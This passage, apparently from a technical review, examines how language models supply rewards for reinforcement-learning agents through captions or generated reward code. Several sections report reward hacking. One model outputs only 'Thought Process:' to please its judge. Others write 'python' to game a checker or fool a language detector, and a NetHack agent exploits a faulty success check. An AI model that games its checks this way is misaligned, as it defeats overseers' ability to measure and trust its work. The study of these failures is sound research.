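The sentence also works for only one fold. Folding the cloth in half from left to right requires the point in row i and column j to meet the point in row i and column 7 − j, which gives 32 different pairs. As Wang and colleagues say, the relevant points change. A designer can work out new pairs for each task, or print all 64 positions and leave the language model to find the pairs among 192 numbers. Outside a simulator, somebody also has to estimate those positions from camera images, where a folded cloth hides part of itself.

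Their argument is strongest when nobody can measure the keypoints or the task changes too often for anyone to choose them. In a simulator with a fixed task, it matters less that cloth is hard to describe in everyday words, because the description can use numbers.

### The cost of a fuller description

Printing every variable can make a description long. The cloth has 192 numbers per step, so one of Tu and colleagues' comparisons between two ten-step trajectories would contain 3,840 numbers, or about 19,000 tokens at five tokens per number.

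Describing the cloth would take roughly twenty times as many numbers per step as their robot-arm prompts. Language models often make worse judgements when the relevant facts are part of a long input, and this is a greater concern than the cost. A full training run of their method with GPT-4o-mini cost about $2.19, and even twenty times that would be only about $44.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave models the values of 50 integer variables and asked for the sum of three of them. This resembles picking a few coordinates out of a long state vector. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, was right 96% of the time when the question came directly after the list. When the researchers inserted unrelated essays to bring the input to about 7,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to under 40%, although it could still recite the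 list nearly as well as before. GPT-4o and Gemini stayed at 100% with as many as 30,000 tokens of padding, but their padding was blank space, which is less distracting than essays. Thousands of other coordinates might be more confusing than either kind of padding.

Large grids have also caused problems. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on text grids, with tasks that included sliding a marker from place to place. The models did well on the smallest grids, starting at 5 by 5, but accuracy dropped quickly as the grids grew and was effectively zero beyond 70 by 70. Asking the models to write out intermediate steps made no significant difference.

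Leaving out irrelevant material can help. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) asked models how objects in a written description lie relative to one another. Llama 3.1 70B benefited most from grids that left out the objects irrelevant to the question. With the full set of coordinates, its accuracy was 85% on one-step reasoning questions and 67% on ten-step ones.

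Stronger models are much better at recognizing shapes from lists of coordinates. In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) gave models lists of block coordinates and asked them to name the shapes, such as rows, columns and cubes. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for similar shapes, GPT-4o scored 53 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 87. The stronger models rarely confused rows with columns. A reward provider would face the same problem if ELLM's captioner listed the position of every plant without saying that the plants formed a row.

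Gemini still had trouble when a task combined several difficulties. It scored 62 out of 100 on a test where it had to follow directions around the grid, pick two structures out of a single list of blocks that also included distractors, and determine where one structure was relative to the other. Training on examples can make up for a model's small size. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on naming shapes from 23 to 93.

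The best models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and probably make fewer such mistakes. Other methods can reduce the errors without a better model. Du, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4o to copy out the relevant facts, then answer from a shorter prompt containing them, which improved its score on a long-input benchmark by up to 4%. Running code helps more when the question has an exact answer, as it did for the miscounted goal positions in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*.

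If a description omits what distinguishes two states, no model can correct the resulting error. Better models make fewer errors on long descriptions, and code can remove many of those errors. A designer who has a strong model and doubts whether a variable matters should therefore usually include it.

### Choosing what to mention

That advice still leaves the designer to decide which facts could matter, which requires knowing a good deal about what the task rewards. For most of their robot-arm tasks, for example, Tu and colleagues kept 17 numbers that give the position of the arm's tip, the opening of the gripper and the position of the object, each at the current and previous step, along with the target position. In the Reach task, the arm only has to move to a certain point, so they also removed the object's position and the gripper opening, leaving nine numbers.

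Those nine numbers are enough if only the arm's position matters. But if the user would also mind the arm knocking something over on the way, a clean success and a destructive one could have the same description, and the language model could not penalise the damage even if the prompt told it to. People often leave such wishes unstated because they seem obvious, which makes them easy to forget when deciding what to print.

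Leaving out seemingly important information can be harmless. Tu and colleagues removed object rotations from their state descriptions even for Door Unlock, where the robot has to rotate a lock. GPT-4o-mini's labels on that task agreed with the simulator's reward about 72% of the time, about as often as on the button-pressing task. The lock's recorded position presumably changes as it turns, so the description still shows whether the lock has been turned.

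Similar tasks can need different facts. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* uses programs to summarise an agent's history, and these programs differ between household tasks. The program for moving one object to a given place cut the agent's average input from 281 tokens to 82. It tracked the agent's location, the places the agent had searched and the object's location. Programs for other household tasks also recorded properties such as cleanliness and temperature. The best program for moving two objects cut the input by only 7%. A designer who needs a language model to provide the reward usually cannot search for programs this way, because the search depends on reliable reports of success.

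The problem is only partly circular, because it is easier to know which facts matter than how to weigh them. In the water task, the goal is to move the glass as close as possible to a red circle "without causing too many water droplets to spill". The designer has to realise that distance and spillage both matter, but can leave the model to judge how many drops are too many.

Folding cloth is close to the opposite extreme, because the negative of the average distance between the 28 pairs of points is already a usable reward function. A designer who has worked out that description has already done most of the work that the language model was supposed to save.

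Looking at recorded states can reveal some omissions that a designer would not think of in advance. A designer with access to the simulator can save a few thousand states from early training, group them by description and look at the most different states in each group. If a neat row of plants and a scattered pair have the same caption, the designer will see the problem without having to write a reward function first.

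## How wrong descriptions distort the reward

Some descriptions are false. Others are true and detailed enough, but a later step still produces the wrong reward. A false positive reward is given for something that did not happen, and a false negative is a reward the agent should have received but did not.

The error can enter at three points, and each needs a different repair:

- The caption is false, as when a rule prints "The cup is on the shelf" while the gripper is still holding the cup. The designer has to correct the rule.
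- The caption is true, but the step that converts it into a reward misreads it. A program that searches for the word "shelf" would give no reward for "The cup is standing on the top board of the bookcase." The designer has to repair the conversion step.
- The caption is true and complete, but the language model handles its wording badly. Different wording or a stronger model may help.

### A captioner trained on human descriptions

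Du and colleagues tested how well ELLM works when its captions are imperfect. They replaced the lookup table that names each action in Crafter with a learned captioner, which they trained on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP converts the screens before and after the action into vectors.
2. The system adds data from the simulator, showing how the inventory and the set of objects in view have changed.
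3. A small trained network turns all of this into ten vectors, and GPT-2, an early language model, writes a caption that continues from them.

The captions are full sentences, such as "You collected a sapling from the ground." They vary more than the table's short phrases, so the researchers used a lower similarity threshold, 0.5, to match captions to goals.

They then measured the errors on recorded play by an expert agent, with 27 to 100 examples of each achievement. The false negative rate averaged 11%, but it was 100% for "chop grass". Chopping grass in Crafter produces a sapling, and the people who wrote the training captions had mentioned the sapling instead of the chopping. The resulting captions were true, but the similarity measure did not match them to the goal.

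False positives often arose between goals that shared a word, such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". An agent that chopped a tree was very likely to trigger the rewards for both "chop tree" and "chop grass". If the language model suggested "chop grass", an agent that chopped a tree would probably earn the reward, but one that chopped grass earned nothing for that goal. Du and colleagues describe the false positive rate as rather high but give no average. Their test also counts false captions and misread captions together, so we can't tell from it how often the captioner itself was wrong.

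ELLM's performance fell with the learned captioner but stayed fairly good across three training runs. Some features of the experiment helped. The simulator data gave the captioner strong clues, since a new sapling in the inventory implies that the agent collected one. The system also captioned only successful actions, so the captioner didn't need to detect failed attempts. ELLM's limit of one reward per goal in each episode also caps the reward an agent can gain from a false positive. When the researchers removed this limit in a separate test, agents learned only to repeat a few easy goals.

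The experiment is therefore good evidence that ELLM can tolerate some confusion between real achievements. It is much weaker evidence of how ELLM would perform on a robot whose captioner has only a camera image and must also detect whether anything happened.

### A complete description that GPT-3 handled badly

The matrix games, in which GPT-3 had to pick the outcomes that met a goal, are an example of the third fault. Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs, so mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma might have the payoffs that normally belong to mutual betrayal. The prompt still described the shuffled game accurately.

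Stating the goal in the prompt improved GPT-3's accuracy by 48 percentage points with the usual payoffs, but by only 36 points with the shuffled ones. The shuffle should have made no difference, because all four goals depend only on the payoffs. For example, the outcome with the greatest total welfare is the one with the largest sum of payoffs, whichever actions lead to it. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included these famous games, usually with the same payoffs for each pair of actions.

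They did not test that explanation, and current models could probably do these sums easily. A similar mistake is still possible when a description resembles a familiar situation but differs in one important detail, as with a platform game in which collecting coins lowers the score.

Some wordings can also make a judge approve an answer that deserves no credit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on faulty reward checks for language models, describes a model that learned during training to output phrases that sound like the start of an explanation, because its judge approved of them. By the end, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". The model could exploit its judge this way because it wrote the text the judge read. An agent described by a fixed template has much less scope to do so, since its behaviour can only determine which of the template's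 sentences the judge receives.

### When most rewards are unearned

Even a low false positive rate can make most rewards false if the rewarded event is rare. Take an invented example, in which an event happens on 1% of steps. The reward system misses 11% of these events and gives a false reward on 5% of all other steps. In 10,000 steps there are 100 real events, of which 89 earn a reward. The other 9,900 steps produce 495 false rewards. The share of rewards that the agent has earned is

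$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.89}{0.01 \times 0.89 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%.$$

The table shows what happens when the designer reduces one of the error rates.

| False negative rate | False positive rate | Earned rewards | False rewards | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5% | 89 | 495 | 15% |
| 0% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 11% | 1% | 89 | 99 | 47% |
| 11% | 0.1% | 89 | 10 | 90% |

Eliminating false negatives barely helps, while reducing false positives helps a great deal.

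Training can still work when only a low share of rewards is earned. If the false positives are random, the agent receives an average of 0.05 on an ordinary step, whatever it does, and 0.89 on a step where the event happens. Causing the event therefore still raises the agent's average reward for that step by 0.84.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this difference J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. They studied language models that learn to write programs while a checker makes random errors. According to their mathematical model, training works whenever J is above zero, though more slowly as J shrinks. At zero the language model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In their experiments on Python problems, training also switched from improving the language model to making it worse at zero.

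Suppose that all 495 false rewards come from a single situation, such as holding the cup just above the shelf, which the captioner always describes as success. The error rates and J are the same as before, but the agent can now stay in that situation and collect a reward of 1 on every step. If it can cause the real event at most once every ten steps, it earns about 89 rewards in 1,000 steps by doing the task, compared with 1,000 by holding the cup above the shelf.

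### Why training seeks out wrongly described states

If a captioner describes a state too favourably, the agent earns too much reward there, and training makes it return more often. If the description is too unfavourable, the agent earns too little and tends to go elsewhere. False positives therefore often become more common as training proceeds, and false negatives less common, even if the agent does not understand the error or intend to exploit it.

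Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues put this into a formal model in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Each state has a true reward, Ṙ(s), but the agent receives

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the function C_s represents whatever distorts the reward in that state. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In a system that uses language, C_s would include errors in the caption and in the model's judgement of it.

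"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any distortion is possible, no agent can guarantee a loss less than half that of the worst possible agent. For example, a robot that receives high reward in the shower cannot tell from its rewards whether this is a fault or the shower is the real goal. Both possibilities would produce the same rewards, so more training on them does not help. The designer needs other information, such as a list of states where the reward is known to be correct.

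In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors grow. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using deliberately faulty checkers. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, much like the cup rule with its 10-centimetre tolerance. By about the 50th training step, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave, and the models stopped improving.

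The researchers then halved the accepted range to cover only answers on one side of the correct value. This checker made fewer mistakes before training, but the models trained with it ended up worse, probably because it pushed them towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

The damage also depends on what the agent has to do to trigger the false reward. A checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" left accuracy at 64%, compared with about 86% for a correct checker, because a model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an arbitrary number as its output.

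The hovering cup is probably one of the milder cases. An agent has to pick up the cup and carry it to the shelf before it can earn the false reward, so it would learn most of the task and then stop improving.

Tests on recorded behaviour can miss this problem. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues trained a VLM-based reward model for Crafter, and 98% of the matches it accepted on a test set were correct. But agents trained with its rewards scored 10.8, while agents trained without them scored 16.8. Huang and colleagues blame false positives in situations unlike those in the test set. Some of the gap may instead come from the fixed list of instructions the agents also had to follow, which did not suit the game.

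### The imagined oracle in NetHack

The Motif agent that hallucinated the oracle also exploited an error, but in the task's success check rather than in a caption. The check is part of the NetHack Learning Environment, the software that defines the task. It was subject to aliasing because the real oracle and the hallucinated one looked the same. Nothing suggests that the game messages behind Motif's own reward were false or that the language model misread them.

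Klissarov and colleagues call the behaviour "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to unwanted behaviour when combined. Motif's reward encouraged skills that helped the agent survive for thousands of turns, long enough to meet and kill the right monster. The task's reward then made it worthwhile for the agent to hallucinate.

Agents trained only on the task's reward did not discover this trick. But they also made no useful progress on the task, so their not finding it is weak evidence that the task's reward was safe by itself. A simpler explanation is that the check was always faulty and Motif produced the first agent skilled enough to exploit it.

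A faulty captioner could likewise remain harmless while the agent is too weak to reach the states that the captioner describes wrongly. The fault would then appear only when a better algorithm or an additional reward makes the agent more capable.

### Why false positives usually do more harm

An agent can often learn to avoid false negatives. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost every correct answer. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at the arithmetic problems, though more slowly than with a correct checker.

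In the matrix games, some goals have two correct outcomes, and an agent needs to learn only one of them, so it can succeed even if GPT-3 misses the other. This helps explain why the agents' accuracy averaged 0.88 when that of GPT-3's labels was only 0.61.

Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error more directly in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the player must get through several rooms. Their agents could earn extra rewards for following written instructions. The researchers calculated these rewards from the game's coordinates, which let them introduce specific errors. Most of the agents also received a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In the table, a higher learning score means the agent earned more reward over all of training.

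| Extra rewards | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | All failed | 0% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and small rewards for being near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and instruction rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

An agent could receive rewards for being near a target while falling off a cliff beside it, and agents trained with these rewards visited such dead ends more often. When the order of the instructions did not affect the rewards, agents kept heading for the exit door without first collecting the key.

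An agent with only the novelty bonus is equivalent to one that misses every instruction reward. It did much better than the agents with false positives, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that false positives are worse than missed rewards. But the comparison depends heavily on the novelty bonus. Without it, an agent with no instruction rewards never reached the exit, while an agent with correct ones always did. The table doesn't include an agent with false positives but without the novelty bonus.

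In another experiment, Huang and colleagues either removed a given percentage of the correct rewards or added false rewards at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more, even though each was worth only 0.1 and the agent could collect it only once. The comparison was uneven because a map has many more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage produced many more false rewards than missing ones.

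Huang and colleagues also argue theoretically that if a reward never overstates how close the agent is to its goal, there is a limit to how much it can mislead the agent. If the reward overstates this for some state, the limit no longer holds, because the agent may look for more states like the overrated one. This argument concerns the worst case and does not establish how much harm a typical false positive does.

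When errors are random, false positives and false negatives do similar amounts of harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for 25 combinations of error rates, measured by the reward from unit tests, which check whether a program works. With 5% false negatives and 50% false positives, the best reward during training was 0.878. With the rates swapped, it was 0.896. At rates of 15% and 50%, the order reversed, with 0.886 when false positives were more common and 0.860 when false negatives were. Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs, and the paper warns against concluding from them that one kind of error is generally preferable.

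Gupta and Joshi report a small difference between the effects of false negatives and false positives in the experiments by Rad and colleagues. With J fixed at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

The large difference comes from false positives that an agent can repeat. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the harm depends more on whether the agent can find and reproduce an error than on how often it occurs. Their evidence is mostly about language models that solve mathematics problems, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the conclusion also holds for agents that move around an environment, but far fewer experiments have tested this.

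### When false negatives are worse

False negatives do more harm when the agent has no other way to earn the reward. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with only one good state, where a fault makes that state's reward zero. Every state then appears equally worthless, so the agent has no reason to stay in the good one. Egashira and colleagues make a similar point about a checker that rejects every answer in some subject, since the model can't earn a reward there by changing its answers.

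Missing rewards also matter more when other skills depend on the unrewarded one. Du and colleagues found that ELLM's language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone. An agent that never learns to make one cannot reach anything that requires stone. The language model's suggestions caused this error, but a captioner that never recognised a new pickaxe would have the same effect.

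Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their very difficult tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore. For example, a small, one-time reward for holding the cup above the shelf would probably speed up learning, as long as putting the cup down earned much more.

Raising a system's similarity threshold can reduce false positives at the expense of more false negatives. Huang and colleagues tested a strict version that gives a reward of 1 only once per instruction, and only when the match is strong. They set the threshold to accept about 90% of correct matches, knowing it would miss the other 10%. One agent's score in the MiniGrid puzzles rose from 12.4 to 31.2. In Crafter it rose only from 9.4 to 10.7, and in Montezuma's Revenge it fell slightly. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the threshold,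 because limiting each instruction to one reward also stops agents from collecting the same reward repeatedly.

They also tried reducing the reward for any instruction that the system detected very often, on the theory that frequent matches are suspicious. This helped in MiniGrid and Montezuma's Revenge but lowered the score in Crafter, where the player must drink water repeatedly to survive.

A designer should check the false negative rate for each goal separately before raising a threshold. An average rate of 11% is acceptable if the agent earns the reward most of the times it reaches each goal, but ELLM's average included a goal for which the agent never earned the reward. The designer should also check for false positives repeatedly during training, on states that the current agent has reached.

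Occasionally using a correct but resource-intensive check can also help. Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker on one training step in ten, which was enough to get the models past most of the plateaus. They needed it on every second step to prevent the collapse that "python" caused.

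## Reward code that reads state variables

A designer can avoid describing every state by asking the language model for reward code. The model reads the goal and an account of the environment's variables once, and the program it writes then computes the reward at every step:

$$r(s,a) = f(v(s), a)$$

Here v(s) is the set of variables the environment makes available, such as positions and joint angles, and f is the reward code. The function v replaces the state-to-text function d. Aliasing is still possible, and the minimum error of Δ/2 applies if two states have the same values for every variable in v. But v can contain hundreds of exact numbers without making the model's judgement worse, because the model does not read them.

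### Three ways to introduce the variables

Three systems from 2023 established this approach, all using that year's versions of GPT-4. Current models write much better code, so the success rates below are mostly of historical interest. The systems differ in how much material people prepared for the model.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, prepared the most. For each type of robot, they wrote a template of sentences about its movements, with gaps for choices and numbers. One call to GPT-4 fills the gaps for a request such as standing on two back feet. A second call translates the completed template into calls to a small library of reward functions, which the researchers also wrote. The total reward has the form

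$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(e_i(s,a,\theta_i)\big).$$

Each e_i is an error, such as the height of the robot's body minus a target height θ_i. The function n_i turns the error into a non-negative size, and w_i is the error's weight. If the target is 0.30 metres, the body is at 0.25 metres, the weight is 2 and n_i is the absolute value, this term contributes −0.1 to the reward. GPT-4 can combine the errors in the library and set their weights and targets, but it cannot add a new kind of error.

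A planner then uses a simulator to search for actions that earn a high reward, so this system does not train an agent by reinforcement learning. It handled about 90% of 17 tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot hand. A comparison system, in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movements, handled 50%. The template helped, because without it GPT-4 often wrote code that rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand towards the handle.

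*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) gives GPT-4 a summary of the environment as Python classes and lets it write the reward freely. In the summary for one set of robot-arm tasks, a rigid object has a position, an orientation and a velocity, and short comments explain each variable. Running the code and returning any error messages to GPT-4 reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on these rewards did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on expert-written rewards.

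The freedom to use any variable mattered for objects with complicated shapes. Xie and colleagues adapted Language to Rewards as a comparison, and it worked on only two of their tasks in the ManiSkill2 simulator. Its library treated an object as a single point, which poorly represents a swivel chair that a robot has to push. The Text2Reward summary instead included a function that returns many points on the object's surface.

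Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, removed the hand-written summary. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes the observations, and GPT-4 reads that code directly. Eureka then improves the reward by trial and error:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each one that runs.
3. A fitness function, which people wrote for the task, scores the trained agents.
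4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

A search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per environment, so one task could take up to 400 training runs. Eureka matched or beat expert-written rewards on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. Removing the record of the reward's parts lowered the average score by 28.6% on the nine tasks tested. With a staged training programme, Eureka also taught a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen.

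### Exact arithmetic and readable mistakes

Code calculates distances correctly at every step, which avoids the mistakes that language models make when they compare long lists of coordinates. The number of calls to the model also does not depend on the length of training. One Eureka search needs 80 reward functions whether the agents take a thousand steps or a billion.

People can also read the code. Here is a simplified version, with clearer names, of a reward that GPT-4 wrote in Text2Reward for lifting a cube by 20 centimetres:

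```python
def reward(cube, gripper, goal=0.20):
    reach = distance(gripper.center, cube.center)
    height = cube.center.z
    r = 0.2 * gripper.holds(cube) - 0.4 * reach
    r -= 0.4 * abs(height - goal)
    if height >= goal:
        r += 0.1 * (height - goal)
    return r
```

The agent earns more as the gripper approaches the cube, receives 0.2 for holding it, and loses reward in proportion to the cube's distance from the goal height. The simplified version leaves out a small penalty for large movements.

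This reward function contains a mistake much like the one in the cup example. The variable `cube.center.z` is the height of the cube's centre, which is 2 centimetres when the cube is resting on the ground. Lifting the cube by 20 centimetres should therefore bring its centre to 22 centimetres, but the reward is highest at 20. When the gripper is at the cube's centre and holding it, the function returns 0.200 at 20 centimetres and 0.194 at 22. The expert-written reward for the same task adds the missing 2 centimetres, and so does a version that GPT-4 wrote after seeing an example from another task.

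The difference is small, and an agent might overshoot and succeed anyway. The summary also listed half the cube's width, so GPT-4 had the information it needed but used it wrongly. A reader can find this mistake in code in a minute, but it would be very hard to find in a neural network's reward.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds an automatic check that can catch some bad rewards before training. The system, CARD, applies a new reward function to recorded episodes and tests whether successful episodes receive more reward per step than failed ones. It uses the average per step because successful episodes often end early, so a long failure could otherwise collect a higher total. If too many failures outrank successes, the system skips that training run and GPT-4 revises the code. Agents trained on CARD's rewards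 matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 tasks. The check needs reliable records of which episodes succeeded, and it cannot detect a loophole that no recorded episode has used.

Readable reward code can also miss requirements that nobody stated, because it only responds to what its author thought of when writing it. When Xie and colleagues asked for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, it ended up upside down. A person watched the video and said which way the body should face, and the next version of the reward produced the intended pose. A language model that judges descriptions of episodes might have noticed the problem during training, if the descriptions mentioned orientation.

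### Who supplies the variables

Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, rests on the assumption that reward code "does not need to handle perception", because it works with variables that already exist. Experts who knew the environment wrote its summary, which included two especially useful functions for checking whether the gripper has grasped an object and whether an object is still. Someone had to decide what counts as a grasp, including the largest acceptable angle between the fingers and the object. A programmer makes the same kind of decision when writing a rule that prints "The gripper is holding the cup."

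Eureka needs source code that exposes the environment's variables and makes clear what they are. Ma and colleagues state only the first requirement, which they call easy to satisfy, and in a simulator it usually is. The second can depend on comments in the code. In one version of a humanoid walking task, the observation is a single array of 376 numbers, explained in a long comment. Without the comment, GPT-4 would have little reason to think that position 11 holds the angle of the right knee. With it, Eureka's agent scored 7.68 on the task's speed measure, compared with 5.92 for an agent trained on the official reward.

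Ma and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 never to add input variables that the environment does not have. This prevents code that refers to measurements that don't exist, but a missing variable remains unavailable through all five rounds of the search.

The fitness function can also miss part of the task. In one of Eureka's tasks, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket, with small balls standing in for the water. The benchmark's success check only requires the kettle's spout to come within 0.05 units of the bucket, and does not count the balls. A hand that held a full kettle beside the bucket would pass. Eureka's search could therefore select a reward function that ignored pouring, and the fitness score would not favor one that measured the water.

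In another task, "DoorCloseInward", the written description conflicts with the check. The description calls for opening a closed door, while the check requires the door handles to be close together, which presumably means that the doors are shut. GPT-4 reads the description, but the system selects rewards using the check.

Despite such errors, human designers may generally know which variables matter but be less skilled at building a reward from them, as Ma and colleagues suggest. They gave Eureka a human-written reward as its starting point on several tasks. The resulting rewards beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on all of them, even where the human reward was poor. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the choice of variables, because a human reward also contains formulas and weights that could have helped.

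### Searching for the right variables

Several later systems automate part of this preparation. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, focus on which variables the reward should read. Their system keeps a table that records, for each variable, how often earlier reward functions used it and how much success it has been associated with. If a reward that reads three variables produces an agent with a 60% success rate, each variable receives a credit of 0.2. GPT-4 uses the table to prioritize variables with high credit and little use.

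Dividing the credit evenly is crude, because a useless variable gains as much as an essential one when they appear together. Repeated trials should reduce this problem if the variables appear in different combinations. The system also separates choosing variables from revising formulas. In odd-numbered rounds, GPT-4 looks for different variables. In even-numbered rounds, it keeps the variables and changes the formulas if the best reward so far has reached a set success rate.

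Heng and colleagues tested the method on the same 20 two-handed tasks as Eureka, with the same number of reward functions. It did better than Eureka on nine, equally well on five and slightly worse on six. They attribute the six losses to success thresholds that were too high, and lowering the threshold reversed the result on the two tasks they retested. The simulator supplied the list of variables in every case, and a system built to choose from that list still gained only a modest advantage. This fits the idea that choosing from a well-labelled list is not the hardest part of reward design.

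*OCALM*, by Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, uses software called OCAtari to list the type, position, size and colour of every object on the screen in Atari games. A language model, prompted in stages, then writes functions for relationships between objects, such as whether a car has hit a chicken, uses them in a reward function, and rescales the rewards to lie between −1 and 1. The agent plays from greyscale images, so only the reward function needs the list of objects.

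Agents trained this way never received the game score, but in Freeway and Seaquest they performed almost as well as agents trained on it. In Pong they improved but still performed much worse. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

Freeway shows why a list of objects may not be enough. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, but the list can contain more than one chicken. Without the step on relationships, the reward code failed to identify the player's chicken, and the agent learned nothing useful. In the successful version, a code comment states the assumption that the player controls the leftmost chicken. This was correct, but it could not be established from each object's type and position. A variable marking the player's chicken would have removed the need to guess.

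Kaufmann and colleagues used ground-truth data from OCAtari, so their object list is also better than most real systems could get. They note that a trained object detector could replace this data, but they did not test one.

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, automate more of the design. Their system, LIMEN, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write two programs together, one that computes what the agent observes and one that computes its reward. Both read the simulator's raw state. LIMEN trains agents on each pair of programs, measures the agents' success and keeps an archive of good pairs that differ in the number of observed features and the complexity of the reward code. The model then modifies pairs from the archive for 30 rounds.

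The researchers compared this with changing only one of the programs, on three grid puzzles and two robot tasks. They then trained new agents on the best programs, with ten runs each:

- In the medium puzzle, where the agent has to put one object next to another, LIMEN reached 99% success. Searching only for a reward reached 19%, while searching only for observations also reached 99%.
- In the hardest puzzle, with several rooms, LIMEN reached 85%, compared with 1% for the reward-only search.
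- In a task where a robot arm follows a moving target, the reward-only search reached 70%, LIMEN 45% and the observation-only search 0%.

A good reward was therefore not enough in the harder puzzles, because the agent's observations gave it too little information. In the arm task, the raw observations were adequate and the problem was the reward. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that LIMEN did worse there because its observations became too complicated.

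The search was not always reliable. Of five attempts at the hardest puzzle, two found programs with success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%. Asking the model for 30 independent pairs, without feedback from training, was much worse, with an average success rate of 0.8%.

LIMEN shows that a model can turn raw variables into useful quantities. In the puzzles, the model's code scans the grid for the numbers that represent a pyramid and the colour blue, then calculates the distance from the agent to that object. But the model's documentation explained where object types and colours were stored. In the arm task, the documentation listed a variable that already contained the distance between the gripper and the target, and success meant keeping its average below 2 centimetres. Most of the link between the goal and the state was therefore in place before the search began.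 Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that LIMEN relies on privileged simulator information and an external measure of success.

Reward code still depends on state variables when images are added to the prompt. Narin (2024), in *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4V pictures and videos of the agent along with Eureka's usual inputs. Scores rose on both robots tested, but the finished reward code still read simulator variables.

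### Measuring the variables outside a simulator

Reward code moves the grounding problem from sentences to variables. This usually works very well in a simulator, because the simulator has to store every object's position in order to run, its developers have already named most of the variables, and the values are exact. Someone still has to check that the list of variables includes everything the goal depends on, but only once per environment.

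Training in a simulator can also remove the need to measure the reward in the real world. Xie and colleagues trained agents in simulation to pick up and stack cubes, then transferred the policies to a real robot arm. The real robot was no longer learning, so it needed no reward, but its policy still needed the cubes' positions as input. An image model called SAM outlined each cube, a depth camera supplied points on the cube's visible surface, and the system estimated the cube's position and orientation from this incomplete set of points.

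Yu and colleagues also had to estimate the state for their real robot. They used an object detector and a depth camera to fit a box around each object, and a printed marker to locate the tabletop. The planner used these estimates to set up its simulation and choose actions. If a box had been in the wrong place, the planner would have chosen actions that earned reward in a simulated scene that did not match the real table.

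Both demonstrations involved a few solid objects on a flat surface. They give little reason to expect success with cloth, which may have no convenient set of variables to describe it, or in a cluttered kitchen where objects hide one another. LIMEN's quadruped task adds a different difficulty because its best observation program reads the exact force of each push on the robot, which a real robot would have to infer from its own motion.

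If an agent learns on the real robot, measurement errors affect the reward directly. Suppose a camera estimates the height of a cup's base to within 3 centimetres, and the reward code uses that estimate to check whether the cup is on the shelf. A cup at rest could appear to be 3 centimetres above the shelf, so the code needs a tolerance of at least that much to avoid false negatives. But a cup held 4 centimetres above the shelf could then appear to be only 1 centimetre above it and earn the reward, so no change to the height rule can fix both errors.

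Robots usually measure their own joints much more accurately than they measure other objects. Requiring the fingers to be open wider than the cup would rule out the hovering cup, even with the same poor camera. A designer who plans to train on real hardware should look for accurately measured variables like the finger opening before asking a model to write the reward, and include each measurement's likely error in the list that the model reads.

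## How vision-language models turn images into rewards

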